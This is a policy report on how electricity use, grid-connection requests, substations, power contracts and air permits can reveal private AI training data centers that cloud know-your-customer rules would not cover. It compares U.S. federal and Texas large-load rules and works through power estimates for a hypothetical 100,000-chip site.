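# Electricity, grid-connection and permitting records as evidence of private AI training facilities

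## What does cloud customer screening miss, and why look at electricity?

AI developers build large models in data centers, which are halls of specialised chips that draw as much electricity as a town or, in the biggest cases, a city. The chips are used for training, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well on a body of data, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. A developer can own the chips or rent them from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. A private training site is a data center where an organisation trains models on machines it controls, without a cloud provider. Such sites are not necessarily secret, and some are famous. They need power, cooling, buildings and usually several official permissions, and outsiders can often read the resulting paperwork. Researchers who map the AI industry already rely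 on it. This paperwork matters for regulation because the best-known proposal for finding out who trains large models would require cloud providers to check their customers, and so would not cover a developer that has no cloud provider.

### Checks on people who rent computing power

Cloud customer screening, also called know-your-customer, is modeled on banking, where the law requires banks to establish who their clients are and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. Their scheme measures each customer's computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, because the total used to train a model is a rough guide to its capability. A provider bills by the chip-hour and knows which chips it has rented out, so it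 can work out a customer's total without looking at any code or data. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of the time, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of it. Above the threshold, the provider would verify the company and its owners, ask in general terms what the computing was for, keep records, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile.

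They expected some customers to cheat. A customer could split one big project into pieces that each stay under the threshold, spread the pieces over several providers, or hide behind a shell company. They proposed that providers pool information and that the government make spot checks.

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had proposed a similar rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American companies that rent out servers and storage ("infrastructure as a service") to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and tell the department when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal did not cover American customers. Some commenters on an earlier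 notice had doubted that even the checks on foreign customers would work, since capable hackers know how to get past them.

Comments closed in April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI law, still listed the proposal as not enacted in a version based on a March 2025 copy. By then President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, the one on AI training. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's account of the bureau's main actions up to June 2026, does not mention the proposal. It is also missing from the pending, completed and withdrawn rules in a summary of the department's 2026 rulemaking agenda by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That summary covers only rules that affect international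 trade, so the absence doesn't prove that the department has dropped the proposal, but a proposal binds nobody until it becomes a final rule.

US policymakers have since focused more narrowly on remote access by foreigners, especially Chinese firms that rent abroad the chips they are not allowed to buy. According to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of advanced chips much as it controls their export. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports JPMorgan's assessment that enforcing the act could require Asian cloud providers to verify their customers and obtain licences. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily,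 according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). On November 16 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule that, according to Mint, tightens controls on remote access to advanced chips through data centers in third countries.

All of these measures depend on one party letting another use its machines. A developer that buys 100,000 chips and installs them in its own building signs no rental contract, gets no bill by the chip-hour, and has no supplier tracking its total use. The 2024 proposal described its subject as "servers offered for rent or lease", which excludes servers a company keeps for its own use. The same gap applies to a cloud company that trains models on its own machines, even if it screens every outside customer carefully.

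Egan and Heim noticed this gap. They thought a wider definition of "compute provider" might cover technology companies that use their chips internally, but that the Commerce Department would probably need a new executive order to apply it. The government could instead require owners to report their clusters. Egan and Heim did not treat the gap as urgent, though. They wrote that the amount of computing required made it impractical for most AI developers to build and maintain their own data centers. That may still be true of most developers, but the largest AI data center by computing capacity now belongs to a company that develops its own models.

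### Announced, half-known and undeclared sites

That data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and its owner is SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, credits it with computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit of comparison. Colossus 2 is openly announced and run by its owner, so the customer's identity, the first thing customer screening would establish, is already public. Outsiders still don't know how much computing has gone into one project or when a new project on an unusual scale begins, both of which a cloud provider would know.

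At other sites, the public knows the owner but not the user. Epoch AI ranks DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, fifth in the world by power and also lists a sister site at Kempas, but doesn't link either to an AI developer. By contrast, its entry for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, lists Oracle as the owner and identifies OpenAI as the user in the site's name. DayOne builds data centers for others. Such a landlord may supply the halls, power and cooling while the tenant brings its own chips. If the tenant trains models on those chips, it has a private training site in someone else's building. Because the landlord rents out no servers, it would arguably have fallen outside the 2024 proposal too.

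Some sites may also be undeclared, whether the owner has disguised the building as another kind of plant or has told no one what it is for. People who think about international agreements on AI focus on this case, because a government under such an agreement might have strong reasons to hide a data center. An outsider would have to discover that the site exists before asking who runs it.

Most of the large owner-run sites that analysts have found so far belong to the first two groups. Epoch AI compiles its list, currently 96 sites, from satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build data centers. Such a list will include few sites that leave no public traces, so it is weak evidence about how many undeclared sites exist. It is better evidence that sites in the first two groups are common and very large, and that the records are good enough to find them.

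### Why electricity is a candidate

Every chip that does computing work draws power, whoever makes it, and practically all of that power becomes heat that the building has to remove. This matters because AI hardware is becoming more varied. Google and Amazon use their own chips (TPUs and Trainium), while Meta, Microsoft and xAI rely mainly on Nvidia. JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest, in a report summarised by NDTV Profit, puts Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025. Tracking only Nvidia's sales would therefore miss a growing part of the industry, but all of these chips need electricity.

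Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include electricity monitoring among ten ways to detect forbidden data centers or training runs. They argue that an observer who can measure the energy reaching a site with reasonable accuracy should be able to estimate the number of FLOP and judge whether the site is bigger than the rules allow. They also suggest using infrared cameras to look for waste heat. They caution that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. They add that an owner can avoid detection by putting the data center inside a power plant, where its consumption is hard to separate from everything else, or by building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

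They envision a government monitoring electricity use on the grid through espionage or with measuring devices. Applications and permits can be read without espionage, but they show the load an owner has requested or has permission to supply, which can differ from what the machines use on a given day.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Few companies make advanced AI chips, so the supply chain is comparatively easy to monitor, and chips are more closely tied than buildings to the activity that a regulator cares about. Covert data centers may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which spreads the training of one model across many sites, so no single site has to be conspicuous.

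This seems right for the problem they set themselves, a rich state determined to cheat. But chip tracking has its own, different blind spots. Wasil and colleagues name two ways to evade monitoring of chip imports: making chips at home and using older ones. Both still require electricity, and older chips need more of it for the same computation. Chip tracking on the scale that Scher and Thiergart describe also needs inspectors or new hardware security features, most of which do not exist yet. Utilities and permit offices already collect their records for reasons unrelated to AI. Electricity therefore makes sense as a second line of evidence. It works best where the computing is concentrated in one place, and its strength depends on how much power a training site needs.

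### From chips to megawatts

Watts measure the rate at which a site uses electricity. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, about what a small electric heater draws. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. IT power is the part of a site's power that goes to computing equipment. The rest goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical gear. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by its IT power, so a site with a PUE of 1.3 needs 130 MW in all to supply 100 MW of computing.

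Epoch AI puts total power at 20% to 50% above IT power, a PUE of 1.2 to 1.5. The 96 sites in its data have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total power, which gives an average PUE of 1.3.

Now take a site with 100,000 H100s. Nvidia rates the chip itself at up to 700 watts, but a chip needs processors, memory and fans around it. The company's standard server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. The sum then goes as follows, with a tenth added for network switches and storage (an assumption, and a round one):

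- Servers: 100,000 × 1.3 kW = 130 MW
- IT power, with networking and storage: 130 MW × 1.1 = 143 MW
- Whole site, at a PUE of 1.3: 143 MW × 1.3 = 186 MW

With a PUE between a little over 1.2 and 1.4, the owner has to arrange for about 175 to 200 MW of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that 50 MW would power a small city like Albany, New York, so this site could use three and a half to four times that much. It would add nearly 2% to New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because machines sit idle or need maintenance, so meter readings would be lower than the figure in an application.

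The figure of 1.43 kW calculated above is for the H100, which is no longer a new chip. By Epoch AI's numbers, Colossus 2 has 946 MW of IT power for its 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kW for each. The figure for Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, is 1.27 kW. An analyst who knew only the load at Colossus 2 and assumed it was full of H100s would estimate that it had about 660,000 of them and miss two-fifths of its computing capacity. Estimates can be more accurate when the analyst knows the hardware, but power alone gives only a rough indication of computing capacity.

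The same arithmetic lends some support to the worry about distributed training. Scher and Thiergart mention that sites with 5,000 chips each could be combined for a forbidden run. With H100s, such a site would need 9 or 10 MW. Egan and Heim cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW, only a minority of which held AI chips. Twenty of the small sites would match the 100,000-chip site, and each could pass for an ordinary commercial data center if judged by its electricity use alone.

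## What do grid connections, substations and power contracts reveal?

An owner that keeps its computing in one place will find it harder to pass for an ordinary commercial customer. If a developer wants to build the site with 100,000 H100s, rounded up to 200 MW, the local utility can't supply it from the wires along the street. The utility must first study whether the grid can carry the load, and then it usually has to build a substation, where transformers step high-voltage electricity down for the site, and perhaps a new transmission line to reach it. This work creates dated records of the load's size and location, often well before the machines arrive. But the most detailed records stay in the utility's files, and the ones that outsiders can read often omit the customer's name.

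### From first inquiry to switch-on

The developer, or an agent looking for land on its behalf, starts by asking one or more utilities whether they could supply 200 MW in a certain area by a certain date. This inquiry isn't binding, and the utility has no reason to publish it. The utility may know the customer only by a code name.

A formal load request follows. By now the utility needs an exact site, a peak load, a schedule for reaching it and technical details of the equipment. The regional grid operator can receive much less detail. In PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, the data center's owner is often not the applicant. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, either an eligible customer applies for transmission service or an existing transmission customer, such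 as a local utility, notifies PJM that it is adding load (*Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, 2026). A utility can also include the 200 MW in the general growth it reports to PJM, in which case PJM's records may contain neither the developer's name nor a separate entry for its site.

Engineers then study what the new load would do to the grid. FERC thinks this should take no more than 60 to 90 days. Their report lists the lines and equipment the grid needs, with their estimated cost and construction time. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in a band of central states, charges a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 deposit for the main study, plus another $200,000 if it has to simulate very fast electrical disturbances.

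Applicants must put up larger sums as the project advances. Texas required most large applicants to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $10 million for 200 MW, by July 24, 2026 to enter its first joint study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Applicants also had to submit evidence that they controlled the site and a notarized attestation, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). The evidence and attestation link the request to a piece of land and a legal entity, although the entity may be a shell company.

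The developer and utility sign a service agreement that sets the maximum load, the start date and usually a minimum payment. The utility then builds the substation and any new line, and the site starts drawing power. After that, meters provide the best evidence. SPP requires real-time data on each large load, equipment to disconnect it remotely, and a device such as a phasor measurement unit, which samples the grid's voltage and current many times a second. Early readings can be especially low. PJM's transmission owners told FERC that many data centers draw much less power when they open than after they expand.

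The table gives rough lead times for a project that takes about three years from inquiry to switch-on.

| Step | Who holds the record | What it contains | Time before switch-on | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inquiry | Utility, perhaps a state development agency | Approximate size, area and date; often a code name | 3 years or more | Rarely |
| Load request and study | Utility, sometimes the grid operator | Site, peak load, growth schedule, equipment | 2 to 3 years | Usually only as part of a regional total |
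| Deposit and proof of site control | Utility, sometimes the grid operator | Legal entity, interest in the land, sum paid | 2 to 3 years | Rarely, though land records may be open |
| Service agreement | Utility; state commission if it must approve | Contracted load, start date, payments | 1 to 2 years | Sometimes, with the main terms redacted |
| Substation and line | Utility, grid operator, state commission | Location, voltage, equipment, date needed | 1 to 2 years | Often, without the customer's name |
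| Operation | Utility, grid operator | Actual electricity use | None | Rarely |

Real projects can differ greatly from this schedule. SPP told FERC that large customers often request service only months before they want to start operating. In Texas, by contrast, developers that posted security in July 2026 were due to learn their share of grid capacity in April 2027 and see a final transmission plan that autumn. The state has since delayed the process.

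### Power plants have public queues, customers mostly don't

Planned power plants are much easier to find. FERC's standard procedures require transmission providers to post a list, called the interconnection queue, of the generators that have asked to connect, with each one's size, county, connection point, type and expected start date. Providers may withhold the developer's name until the parties sign an agreement, but a 200 MW gas plant or solar farm still appears as a separate project with a known location.

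No equivalent list covers large customers. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, tracks more than 10,000 planned power projects. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that the company found no public queue to download for data centers. Three people spent most of a summer assembling the first 500 or so planned data centers from environmental permits, company websites, investor documents and local news.

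US electricity regulation largely explains why grid-connection requests are public for generators but usually not for data centers. Generators compete for access to the same transmission lines, and a public queue helps them check that the line's owner treats them equally. A data center is usually a retail customer of one utility under state regulation, and the utility treats the data center's plans as private business information. Most large utilities are also private companies, so public-records laws generally don't cover their files.

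Outsiders can see forecasts of total demand. ComEd, the utility for Chicago and northern Illinois, told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional demand from large customers by 2040, 6 GW more than it had submitted a year earlier. AES Ohio forecasts more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, enough to nearly triple its current peak. PJM as a whole expected its peak to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. An analyst can use these totals to decide where to look, but couldn't pick out the hypothetical 200 MW site, which would make up less than 2% of ComEd's 11 GW.

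Some public grid records do reveal large new loads. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, reported a set of new load announcements in 2024, many of them large data centers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites it as a useful source. SPP, another grid operator, has a special connection process for generators that exist only to serve a particular large load and are no more than two substations away from it. If such a generator appears in a public queue, an analyst has a good idea of where the load will be, even if nobody has announced a data center.

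### Why Texas has 474 gigawatts of requests

A published list of customers would still include many projects that will never be built. Some requests are speculative. Someone has found promising land and asked for power without a tenant, financing or a firm plan to build, hoping to sell the site to a company that needs one. Other requests are duplicates. If a developer asks four utilities for 200 MW each and intends to accept the first good offer, the utilities' records add up to 800 MW for a single data center. The four requests may even come from four legal entities.

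The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, has an exceptionally large backlog of requests to connect large power users. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reported a total of 438 GW in June. By the end of July it had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The increase of 36 GW in less than two months equals about two-fifths of the grid's record demand, 91 GW on July 22.

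The total is too large to be a forecast of what developers will build. Ninety percent of 474 GW is about 427 GW, or about 22 times the power of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including chips. At that price, building the 427 GW requested in Texas would cost nearly $13 trillion. Some of the requests are for cryptocurrency mining or ordinary cloud storage, which need fewer expensive chips, but the cost would be implausible even at a much lower price per gigawatt.

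Many of the projects requesting grid connections will never be built, so an analyst using the requests to find a private training site would have to investigate a great many to find the few that matter. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) counts more than 1,800 projects seeking connections, which works out to roughly 260 MW each. A 200 MW request would therefore be slightly smaller than average. The number of requests could also help someone conceal a real site.

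Regulators want fewer speculative requests because they waste engineers' time, distort forecasts and may leave other customers paying for lines that nobody needs. They usually respond by charging applicants more and demanding proof that they are serious. This should deter people with little money and a vague plan, but it is less likely to stop rich developers from filing duplicates. By Epoch AI's figure, a 200 MW AI site costs about $6 billion, so $10 million of security is less than 0.2% of the investment. A company in a hurry could reasonably pay that several times over to keep its options open, especially if it expected to recover most of the money.

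It works better to ask directly whether the applicant has requested the same power elsewhere. Both the federal regulator and Texas now want grid officials to have the answer.

### The federal rules

The federal effort began in October 2025, when the Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large loads. FERC opened docket RM26-4 and acted on the proposal in June 2026 by ordering the regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or suggest better ones. The orders give detailed guidance, but Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that they impose no single national tariff, the document that sets a grid's terms and prices.

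In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak load of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. The definition excludes loads that connect directly to a power plant's own facilities, which FERC is addressing separately. PJM could propose a different definition. SPP already uses a broader one that also covers loads of 10 MW or more on lines of 69 kilovolts or less.

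Our 200 MW customer would easily qualify under either definition. The 5,000-chip sites in a distributed training network might not, since they would be at or just below even SPP's lower cutoff. A developer could also divide its 200 MW among five separate 40 MW sites and stay under FERC's 50 MW cutoff. Dividing one site among several grid connections wouldn't avoid the cutoff, because the suggested definition counts them together.

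FERC also asked whether PJM's rules remain reasonable without a requirement to disclose "substantially similar pending transmission service requests" for the same customer. The disclosures would go to PJM, which could then remove duplicates from its forecasts. FERC did not propose to publish each customer's disclosures.

PJM responded on November 16, 2026 with a proposal to create a registry listing every load of 50 MW or more at a single location and its existing service, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). PJM would also study any request for new or increased service, assessing loads and new power plants together in a 12-month process. It has asked FERC for a decision within 120 days and expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027. If FERC approves the proposal, PJM will have something close to the customer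 list that analysts lack. How much this helps outsiders depends on how much of the registry PJM makes public.

Other grid operators have filed proposals with different priorities, including load flexibility, requirements for customers to bring their own generating capacity, and clearer information about costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC's June orders cover only the organized regional markets under its jurisdiction. Much of the Southeast and West has no such market, so the orders don't cover Memphis, the home of Colossus 2.

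States also keep much of the paperwork, because they regulate retail electricity sales and decide where large customers may build. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation, partly because it intruded on state authority. Even a thorough federal reform would therefore leave many records with utilities and state commissions.

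### The Texas rules

Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority over wholesale power, and the state has written its own rules. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers loads of 75 MW or more and allows the Public Utility Commission to set a lower threshold. Applicants for a grid connection must disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or withdraw this one. They must also report backup generators that can meet at least half of the site's demand, and prove that they control the land.

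The similar-request rule covers only requests in Texas, so a developer comparing a site there with one in Ohio has no duplicate to report. FERC's version, applied grid by grid, could miss duplicates in the same way unless grid operators compare the requests they receive.

Texas law lets ERCOT obtain the information that utilities collect, but it makes customer-specific and competitively sensitive information obtained this way confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. The state could therefore hold detailed information about a private training site that a journalist could not get through a records request.

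The commission has been implementing the law in stages. In February 2026 it set minimum standards for the information a utility must submit before ERCOT includes a proposed large load in its forecast. In March it required its own approval before a new large load could share a meter with certain existing power plants. On September 18 it adopted the main connection standards, which were milder than the draft. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and extended projects' deadlines for switching on. According to *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026), the draft fee was $50,000 per megawatt, or $10 million for our customer, on top of the refundable security. Without the fee, it will be cheaper for developers to hold a place in the queue that they may never use.

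On August 3, Texas Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the ERCOT queue and halted further approvals until it was finished. ERCOT aims to complete the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). Abbott complained that some data centers had failed to answer a state survey of their water and power use. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advises developers to be ready to document all ownership and controlling interests, along with their projected electricity use, cooling technology and power sources.

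Ownership is the most useful item on that list for finding private training sites, because a load request can otherwise lead only to a newly formed company with an uninformative name. But a landlord that hasn't yet found a tenant can't say who will train models at its site. The directive may also miss sites that run entirely on their own generators and sites in about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's territory.

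### Substations can give a site away

The utility can't easily hide what it builds to meet a load request, even if it keeps the request itself private. The customer's substation will occupy a fenced yard with transformers, switches and incoming high-voltage lines. To distinguish modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories in satellite images, Epoch AI looks for the combination of a substation, cooling equipment and rows of backup generators. American substations usually look like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top. In China, a rectangular building often covers the equipment, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

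According to Epoch AI, even a data center that starts on its own generators will almost always connect to the grid eventually, so it too will usually have a substation nearby. But a substation alone is weak evidence of a data center, because steelworks and chemical plants also need them and one substation can serve several customers.

Records of a planned data center's grid connection can appear before any construction is visible. Utilities and grid operators have to explain why they want to build new transmission equipment, since other customers may share the cost. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth around Dominion Energy's territory in Virginia, largely from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Projects on this scale produce planning presentations, maps and, for major lines, applications to state commissions.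 Dominion's entries in PJM's public planning documents typically give the proposed substation's name, the county, some indication of the load and the date the customer wants service. They describe the customer as a data center but don't name it.

Such an entry may be the best public evidence of our hypothetical site. It ties part of a regional forecast to a particular load at a particular place. An analyst can then search land records around the proposed substation and watch the area by satellite. The full engineering models behind the plan are harder to get, because FERC restricts access to detailed information about critical energy infrastructure.

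Transformer ratings help to put a ceiling on the site's grid power. Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA). One MVA can deliver somewhat less than one megawatt of useful power, because alternating current also moves some energy back and forth without doing work. Suppose a planning document lists four 100 MVA transformers for our customer, and assume that 95% of their rating is available as useful power:

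- All four transformers: 4 × 100 MVA × 0.95 = 380 MW
- With one out of service: 3 × 100 MVA × 0.95 = 285 MW
- Load in the service agreement: 200 MW
- Average use at 70% of that load: 200 MW × 0.70 = 140 MW

An analyst who treated the full rating as consumption would overestimate average use by a factor of 2.7. The utility has installed extra capacity so that one failure doesn't shut the site down, and perhaps so that the customer can expand. The rating is more useful for ruling out claims that are too large. A claim that this site was drawing 600 MW from the grid would almost certainly be wrong, because transformers can exceed their ratings for a while, but not continuously by that much. This limit doesn't apply to power from on-site generation that bypasses the substation.

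Satellite images show the number and approximate size of a site's transformers, but they are less precise than documents because the transformers' ratings aren't legible. Analysts therefore get better estimates by combining images with other evidence. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI collected six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

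### Power contracts may point to the wrong place

Companies often announce their power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts to buy electricity from a particular generator, because they want credit for supporting clean energy. These announcements make PPAs appealing to our analyst, but how much a PPA reveals about a data center depends on whether the contract moves electricity, money or both.

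In a physical PPA, the generator delivers electricity to an agreed point on the grid, where the buyer or a supplier acting for it takes the power. Some data centers cannot arrange this for themselves because states decide who may sell electricity to retail customers. Even in a physical PPA, the delivery point can be far from the data center. Public announcements may also do little to narrow the search. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with Constellation Energy led to the plan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The companies announced the contract's length (20 years) and the plant's capacity (about 835 MW), but not the price. They said the purchase would help match the electricity use of Microsoft's data centers in PJM, which could be anywhere from New Jersey to Illinois.

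A financial or "virtual" PPA reveals even less about location, because the buyer never takes delivery of the electricity. Suppose our developer signs one with a Texas wind farm at $40 per megawatt-hour. The farm sells its output on the Texas market. When the market price is $30, the developer pays the farm the $10 difference. When the price is $55, the farm pays the developer $15. The developer may receive certificates that let it claim the wind power, but its chips could be in Virginia, running on whatever the local utility supplies.

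The size of the contract is misleading too. Our 200 MW site uses 140 MW on average. A wind farm that produces 40% of its maximum output over the year would need a capacity of 350 MW to match that. A press release giving the wind farm's capacity and location would therefore overstate the data center's size and not show where it is. A virtual PPA shows that a company has bought, or expects to need, a lot of electricity, but the company could have signed it for its offices or for data centers that have been running for years.

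Contracts reveal much more when the data center is next to the power plant. Talen Energy announced in 2024 that it had sold a data center campus beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to Amazon. PJM then asked FERC to approve a change to the plant's grid agreement that would have raised the amount of power it could supply directly to the neighboring load from 300 MW to 480 MW. FERC rejected the change that November. Talen's announcement and the public FERC docket showed the location, owner and proposed load, but not how much of the power would go to training.

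Regulators scrutinize these arrangements because they can take power away from other customers or avoid grid charges. FERC has since ordered PJM to create new transmission services for customers that share a connection with a power plant, and Texas now requires the commission approval mentioned above for some of these arrangements. A developer that buys power from the plant next door to skip the queue may therefore create a more specific public record than an ordinary connection application would.

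Special contracts with utilities can also reveal a planned data center. A utility that has to build power plants for one customer usually needs permission from its state commission, which opens a public file for the case, called a docket. In October 2024, Entergy Louisiana applied to build three gas-fired plants with a combined capacity of roughly 2,300 MW, and the application's title described the beneficiary as "a single customer" in north Louisiana. Meta announced its Richland Parish data center about a month later. The terms of the electric service agreement remained confidential, but the public filings disclosed the new plants and transmission equipment, and an analyst could tell from the generating capacity alone that the customer needed a very large amount of power.

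This source is most useful for finding customers that force the utility to do something unusual, which our 200 MW site might not. State commissions have been approving standard tariffs for large loads, which set the same deposits and minimum payments for everyone. Once such a tariff exists, the utility can often sign up another customer without opening a new case. The tariff is public, but it doesn't show who has used it.

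### What wholesale and securities filings add

FERC also requires many wholesale electricity sellers to file public Electric Quarterly Reports, which list the seller, buyer, price, quantity and delivery location for each reportable transaction. They can confirm that a technology company's energy subsidiary bought power in a certain region. They don't normally include the final retail sale to a data center, which is the transaction our analyst most wants to see. If the utility buys 200 MW on the wholesale market and resells it to the developer, the report lists the utility as the buyer. The reports also exclude purely financial PPAs, and sales that stay within the ERCOT grid are generally outside FERC's jurisdiction.

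Securities filings are often better. Cleanview calls investor presentations and quarterly reports a goldmine, especially for smaller companies that build data centers or rent out AI chips. They often give each phase's capacity in megawatts and its expected opening date. Applied Digital, for example, gave investors this kind of detail about its Polaris Forge 1 site in North Dakota. Such companies want investors to know that they have secured power and tenants.

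The largest developers have less incentive to disclose individual sites. A 200 MW site may be too small a part of a giant company's business for the company to mention it separately in its filings, and a privately held AI developer may file nothing at all. In those cases, the other party to the contract is a better lead. A smaller, publicly traded landlord or power producer may have to tell its investors about a deal that its customer would prefer to keep quiet, even if it describes the customer only as a large technology company.

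## What do air, building and water permits reveal?

A developer can keep its name out of a utility's public filings, but it still needs permission from environmental and local authorities to build. Almost every data center has large diesel generators for power cuts. Because diesel exhaust pollutes the air, the owner usually has to describe the generators in an air permit application to a state or local agency before installing them. Outsiders can often download these files or request copies, so the air permit is one of the best documents our analyst can get about a site's electrical equipment. Its main weakness is that it usually covers only backup power, and the largest AI sites increasingly install far less backup than they would need to keep everything running.

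### What an air permit application contains

The Clean Air Act requires companies to get a permit before they build or expand a significant source of air pollution. Regulators add together the emissions of every generator at a site, according to *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* (2026), a guide by the law firm Williams Mullen. A large data center can therefore exceed the threshold for a "major source", which brings stricter rules, even if each generator emits little.

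*A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*, a survey of Virginia air permits by the environmental group Sierra Club, counts about 10,500 generators at the state's data centers. The generators average 2.5 MW, and the average data center has around 20, or 50 MW in all. Two dozen campuses have more than 100 generators each. If those are average-sized, each campus has over 250 MW of backup power, more than our hypothetical 200 MW site would need.

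The application lists the generators with their ratings, and often includes a site plan, because the agency has to know what will burn fuel, how much and where. Epoch AI has also found blueprints, addresses, owners' names and the number of planned buildings in these documents. Backing up the full 200 MW at our site with 3 MW generators would take 67 of them, or perhaps 75 with spares, and an analyst could find them all listed in the application before any arrived.

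Companies can ask an agency to treat parts of a permit application as trade secrets, but the Clean Air Act excludes emission data from that protection. Outsiders therefore have a stronger claim to emission data than to a utility's load study.

The emissions limits in air permits reveal little about a site's size. Most large data centers get a "synthetic minor" permit, in which the owner accepts a cap on fuel, running hours or emissions that keeps the site below the major-source threshold. This avoids a longer review and more expensive pollution controls. A site with 100 generators can have the same emissions limit as a site with 50 if its owner agrees to run each one half as long. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, a news investigation in Texas, found that a Vantage data center near San Antonio had permission to emit 99.8 tons of nitrogen oxides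 a year, just below the local threshold of 100 tons. More than half of the data centers in the investigation had given estimates just below a threshold, so their estimates reflect the legal thresholds more than the size of the sites.

The rules for emergency generators also prevent their everyday use. Federal law lets owners run them for as long as an emergency lasts, but allows only 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, according to Williams Mullen. Owners can't use them to lower their electricity bills at peak times. A permit for diesel backup therefore implies that the site has another source of power, usually the grid, but doesn't show how much power the site uses.

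Later paperwork can show whether the owner followed its plan. Many permits require emissions tests soon after the generators start running, records of the fuel they burn, and reports to the agency after certain outages. Some owners accept a limit on how heavily they can use their generators. An owner that wants to lift that limit as the data center's demand grows will probably need a major change to its permit, which creates another dated record.

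### Two searches through the permit files

In 2025, Business Insider requested permit records from all 50 states and Washington, DC, and used the permits to identify 1,240 data centers. Many applications came from companies with uninformative names, so the reporters traced the owners through emails, addresses and company registers. Even when an owner uses a shell company to be discreet, the application can reveal the connection if the contact person has a parent company's email address or the shell company shares an office with the parent.

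Agencies had redacted the generator capacity in 19 permits. This was a minor problem for a survey of 1,240 data centers, but it could be a serious one for someone investigating one of those 19 sites.

The search didn't find every data center. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) counts more than 3,000 operational data centers in the United States, based on a commercial directory. Business Insider's total is about two-fifths of that, though the comparison is rough because the counts come from different years and may define a data center differently. Small facilities with one or two generators may not need an individual permit. A site with 75 generators should be much harder to miss, at least in a state that keeps good records.

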